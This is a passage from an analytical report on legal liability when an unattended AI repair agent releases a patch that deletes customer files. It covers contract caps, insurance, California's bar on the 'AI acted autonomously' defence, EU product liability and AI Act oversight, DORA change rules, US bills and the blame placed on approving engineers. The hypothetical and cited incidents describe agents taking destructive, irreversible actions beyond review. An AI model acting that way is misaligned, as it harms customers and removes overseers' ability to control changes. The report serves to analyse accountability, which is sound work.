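The vendor's defence is weaker if its product starts in unattended mode, as new incident response plans do in Azure SRE Agent. The filing company could then argue that it never chose that mode. But if the vendor's documentation recommends human review for production, the vendor can show that it gave a warning.

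A cloud host usually has a strong defence, because it can't check whether each customer really wants to delete its own files. A customer can still complain about the service's design, as PocketOS did about Railway's tokens and immediate deletions. A claim is harder to win, because the customer has to show that the host promised something safer.

Many American courts restrict negligence claims between businesses when the loss is purely financial, and leave the parties to the terms of their contract. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on whether the court treats deleted files as damaged property or as a purely financial loss.

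### What a liability cap does

Contracts for software and cloud services commonly cap the supplier's liability at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose both contracts here have such a cap. The building firm pays the filing company $6,000 a year, and the filing company pays the agent's vendor $60,000.

| Situation | The filing company owes | Most it can recover from the vendor | Least it bears itself |
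|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, both caps hold | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| One customer, a court sets aside the customer's cap | $400,000 | $60,000 | $340,000 |
| 200 similar customers, both caps hold | $1,200,000 | $60,000 | $1,140,000 |

In the first situation, the building firm bears $394,000 of its own loss, or 98.5%. In the third, the filing company's problem is the vendor's cap, because such caps usually limit the total paid for all claims combined. A single bad patch can affect every account with the same missing value, so the company should compare the cap with the damage one mistake could cause across all its customers.

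A customer may recover even less than these amounts, because many contracts exclude lost profits or lost data. But caps don't always apply. Contracts often make exceptions for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and California law doesn't allow a party to limit the damages it owes for wilful injury. In England, a court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms.

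The building firm might argue that the filing company was grossly negligent to let an agent change a deletion program without review and without keeping backups out of reach. The filing company would reply that it tested the patch and that other companies work the same way. The argument from common practice gets weaker as more companies publish accounts of agents that deleted data.

### Whether insurance pays

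The filing company may have insurance for what it can't recover from the vendor. An ordinary general liability policy probably won't help, because the standard American wording doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property. Technology errors and omissions insurance fits better, since it covers customers' claims that a service failed. A cyber policy may pay for restoring files, but some cover only attacks, and an attack didn't cause this failure.

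Insurers have also started to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. Berkley's kind of exclusion is a greater risk for a company with repair agents, because it would remove errors and omissions cover, which is the most likely to pay when an agent's change fails.

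If a company stated on its insurance application that a person reviews every production change, and later switched on unattended patching, the insurer might refuse to pay a claim. The company should tell the insurer before it makes the switch.

### California and the claim that the AI did it

In California, the filing company can't defend itself in court by arguing that the agent wrote and released the patch by itself, so nobody at the company decided to delete the files. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) rules out that defence. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

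California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* now bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from using the defence that the AI acted autonomously in causing it. The section would therefore cover the filing company, the agent's vendor and the model's developer. A cloud host that only stored the files would probably not need the defence.

By itself, the law doesn't make any of these companies liable. The building firm still has to prove its case, for example by showing that the filing company didn't take ordinary care. Defendants can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it leaves available.

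Foreseeability is likely to be the more important argument. The filing company could say that it couldn't have predicted this particular patch. The building firm would have what seems a stronger argument, that the company could easily have predicted some kind of wrong deletion because the agent was changing a program that only deletes files. A court would then look at how much care the company took to manage that risk, using its test results, permissions and approval rules as evidence.

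A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence in 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The case is weak guidance for a dispute about deleted business records, because it concerned wrong information and a small sum, but it suggests that the defence may fail even without a law like California's.

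### Private customers in the EU

Suppose the same patch also deleted the family photographs of a private customer in Spain. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, puts this customer in a much better position than the building firm. It treats software as a product, and the customer has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have to write it into national law.

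The photographs qualify because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. The building firm can't claim under these rules because only natural persons can. A self-employed builder is a natural person but still couldn't claim for lost invoices, because those are professional data. Most of the damage a failed repair does to businesses therefore falls outside the directive, and those customers have to rely on their contracts and on national law.

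The private customer could claim against the filing company as the maker of the filing software. DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice on the directive's publication, points to a recital under which developers of AI systems also count as manufacturers, so a claim against the agent's vendor looks possible too. Several familiar defences would be weak or unavailable:

- The filing company can't escape by showing that its software was sound when the customer signed up. The defect came from an update under the company's own control.
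- The vendor can't reduce what it owes the customer because the filing company failed to protect its backups. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, although the customer's own fault may.
- Neither company can rely on a liability cap, because contract terms can't limit this liability.
- A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. That would be hard to argue here, since a test with one missing status would have revealed it.

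If the vendor is outside the EU, the customer may be able to claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the customer can recover the full amount from any of them, and that business can then claim against the others.

Once a customer's claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, and if the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company only has to disclose evidence it has, so a company that never logged its agent's actions has nothing to disclose. The court can still presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that a defect is likely.

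The customer may receive little compensation, because the directive covers the financial losses that follow from the damage and family photographs may have almost no market value. Compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law. The directive leaves data protection law unchanged, so the customer may have a separate claim if the company failed to protect personal data.

### When EU law requires human oversight

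Product liability applies after damage occurs, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is intended to prevent it. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee an AI system while it is in use, which includes being able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. But it covers only high-risk systems. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight as one of several duties for these systems, along with risk management and data quality.

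The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws, such as certain medical devices.

Most repair agents will probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The most relevant entry in Annex III covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the July amendments, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or service efficiency isn't a safety component. The filing company's agent fits that description well, since it keeps a document service running.

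A system still counts as a safety component, whatever its maker calls it, if its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that can restart the control software of a water-treatment plant could therefore fall under Article 14. An agent in a large cloud company's data centre is a harder case. The data centre may be critical digital infrastructure, but losing customers' files doesn't obviously endanger anyone's health and safety.

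A customer can also take on a vendor's duties by using an agent for something the vendor didn't intend. A water company that put a general repair agent in charge of its pumps could become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Buyers should check for that restriction.

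The act applies to providers who sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are established, according to the marked-up text published by Osborne Clarke (2026). A high-risk system on the market before the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption may not last long for repair agents, because their vendors replace models and add actions several times a year.

Even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't require a person to approve every change. A vendor could try to comply by providing live monitoring and a working stop control, but those would be of little use against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

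### Changes at banks and insurers

Financial companies in the EU have stricter rules about changes, whether or not an AI makes them. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and similar companies to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their computer systems in a controlled way. DORA's technical standards also require the function that approves a change to be independent of the functions that request and implement it.

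An agent that writes, approves and releases its own patch would clearly break the second rule. It is less clear whether an automated gate can be the approver. The standards refer to independent functions and don't expressly require a person to approve each change, and under DORA, management approves the change process as a whole. A bank could argue that a gate satisfies the rule if a separate team owns it, the agent can't alter it, and managers have approved its criteria for a narrow class of changes.

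That argument is plausible for a restart or a small traffic shift. For a new patch, a supervisor could reasonably ask who assessed that code. Naming a second copy of the same model would be a poor answer, because it would share many of the first copy's mistakes.

The standards also allow the bank to document, reassess and approve emergency changes after making them. A repair agent could therefore fix an urgent fault overnight before anyone approves the change, but the bank still needs adequate safeguards during the emergency and a proper assessment afterwards. A bank that classified all its agent's repairs as emergencies would be misusing this exception to avoid assessing and approving changes in advance.

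DORA also leaves the bank fully responsible when it buys the agent from a vendor. The two companies can agree in their contract which of them pays, but the bank can't transfer its duties to the vendor.

### Proposals in the United States

Some American proposals would move more of the responsibility to developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft comes from three members of the House of Representatives, one of them a Republican. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

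The rule could help the building firm by allowing a claim against the model's developer, with whom the firm has no contract and therefore no liability cap, but much depends on the final wording. The filing company intended the repair but not the deletion, so a court would have to decide whose intention counts. The draft targets frontier developers, who make the most advanced models, so it might not cover a vendor that builds its agent on another company's model.

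*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties but doesn't mention liability. It calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, so California's rule could remain in force alongside it.

Two earlier proposals are more specific about deployers, the companies that put an AI system to use. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, the act would allow claims against developers on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified the system without authorisation or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, they could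 ask the court to drop them from the case if the developer is solvent and can be sued. Switching on a vendor's unattended mode is unlikely to count as an unauthorised modification, so the filing company might avoid liability under this act even if it had been careless with its backups.

Senator Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 takes a different approach when the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that they would be jointly liable, so the injured party could recover full damages from either one. The draft covers financial harm. Both proposals would also make unreasonable contractual limits on liability unenforceable.

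*House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes an October draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. More drafts may follow when Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A company that signs a contract with an agent's vendor now can't count on any of these rules.

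### The engineer who clicked Approve

Suppose the filing company did require approval, and an on-call engineer approved the patch. After the deletion, the approval is the most visible human act in the sequence, so managers, customers and journalists may conclude that the engineer caused the deletion.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

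The number of requests shows whether the engineer had any real control. Suppose the agent sends 300 approval requests during one on-call week, and three of them are harmful. If the engineer catches each harmful one with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

chance of catching all three = *q*³

| Share of harmful requests the engineer catches | Chance of catching all three | Chance of approving at least one |
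|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 78% |
| 80% | 51% | 49% |
| 95% | 86% | 14% |

At two minutes per request, the engineer would spend ten hours that week on approvals. Even an unusually good reviewer, who catches 95% of harmful patches, would still let one through about every seven weeks. Approval fatigue would make such mistakes more frequent. The company can predict that somebody will eventually approve a bad patch, so it makes little sense to treat that approval as one person's lapse.

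Engineers are sometimes to blame, and Elish's idea allows for that. If the request had stated that the patch would delete the files of 200 active customers, and the engineer had approved it without reading it, that would be a serious mistake, particularly if it was the only request that night. The engineer would be less to blame if the request showed two changed lines of code and a row of passed tests, and was the 280th that week. A fair review would consider whether the engineer had the information, time and authority to refuse. If managers complain whenever an approval takes more than five minutes, the engineer has no real authority to refuse.

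Amazon's reply that the Kiro outage was "user error" has some features of a moral crumple zone, since it leaves out the agent's choice. But Amazon also changed its procedures afterwards, which it would have had less reason to do if it believed one person's carelessness had caused the outage.

The engineer's legal risk is usually smaller than the risk to their job. Employers are generally liable to outsiders for mistakes that employees make at work. California law requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of their work. German courts normally spare employees from paying for slight negligence and divide the loss when the negligence is more serious. An engineer who deliberately bypassed the gate would have much less protection. Even when the law protects an engineer, the employer can dismiss them or name them in a report without winning a lawsuit. Blameless postmortems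 offer some protection against this, but only if managers take part honestly.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

Regulators can also hold an executive responsible who is far removed from the technical work. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new IT system, and the move failed badly. No AI agent was involved. In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. *Former TSB boss fined £81,000 over IT meltdown* (Scottish Financial Review, 2023) reports that the fine was reduced by 30% from £116,600 because Abarca agreed to settle.

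Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with the supplier that carried out the migration. The regulator found that he had failed to ensure that the bank itself obtained sufficient assurance from that supplier before the migration went ahead, according to City AM's *TSB Bank’s ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle*. The rule he was fined under requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business meets regulatory requirements, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains, so the fine didn't depend on Abarca having made a technical mistake.

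A bank's chief information officer who buys a repair agent is in a similar position. If the vendor reports that its agent handles most alerts safely, and the bank lets the agent patch payment software based only on that claim, the officer may have trouble showing that they took reasonable steps. Tests on the bank's own systems, a limit on what the agent can reach and a rehearsed way to stop it would be much better evidence. So would a record of the vendor's answers to difficult questions.

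The precedent applies only to senior managers at financial firms under British supervision, and the filing company has nobody in that position. A failed change also isn't enough by itself to penalise a manager, who can take reasonable steps and still have an outage. The personal fine was about 0.17% of the £48.65 million that regulators had already imposed on TSB. The SEC's order penalising Knight Capital for its faulty release named only the firm.

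The TSB fine avoids the main unfairness of the moral crumple zone. The person fined, unlike an engineer on call at night, could influence the supplier's contract, the checks and the timetable.

### Deployer, vendor or both

One view is that the deployer, here the filing company, should pay. It decided to let the agent work unattended, set the agent's permissions and knew how valuable the files were. It could also have kept backups elsewhere. Its customers did not choose the agent or the vendor, and holding the deployer liable gives those who are injured a simple claim against a company they already deal with.

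The deployer can't repair the model or inspect how the vendor trained and tested the agent. If the vendor can lose only $60,000, it has less reason to spend money on preventing rare disasters, even though one improvement might protect thousands of deployers. A small company has little power to negotiate a better contract, and if it declines to use the agent, its competitors may still use it.

Others would place the liability on the vendor or the model's developer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act argues that liability would give AI companies a reason to prioritise safety in their designs. Vendors choose the default settings, and because they see failures from many customers, they may recognise a dangerous pattern long before any single deployer does.

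But a vendor can't know everything a permission allows an agent to affect. The same command might delete test data at one company and the only copy of customers' records at another. If vendors paid for all the damage, deployers would have less reason to restrict permissions or protect backups. Vendors would probably respond by raising prices or removing the actions that could cause expensive damage. Removing those actions might be an improvement for deletions, but it would also rule out some useful repairs.

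A third approach holds each party responsible for what it controlled. In the filing case, the company controlled the permissions, the backups and the decision to skip review. The vendor controlled the agent's tests and its warnings, and the developer controlled how the model tends to act when a value is missing. This approach fits the facts best because the deletion required several of these conditions at once.

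It is also the most expensive approach to apply. Every party has a reason to blame the others, different companies hold the relevant logs, and, as with the Kiro outage, nobody can calculate each party's share. The building firm could go bankrupt while the experts argue. Joint liability solves this part of the problem by letting the customer recover the full loss from one company and leaving the companies to settle their shares among themselves. The EU already does this for private customers' claims under the Product Liability Directive. However, a deployer with little money could still be ruined before it recovers the vendor's share.

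A vendor and its customer can agree on part of the division of responsibility before anything fails. The vendor might accept liability of up to ten times the annual fee for harm from actions outside the limits the customer set, while the customer bears the harm from actions it expressly allowed. In the filing case, the most the company could recover would rise from $60,000 to $600,000 if the patch was outside those limits. The two sides would need to write the limits precisely enough for a gateway to enforce. If they wrote only that the agent "may repair the cleanup program," they would be left arguing about whether the deletion was part of the repair. They could avoid that dispute by writing that the agent "may not release a change to any program that deletes customer data."
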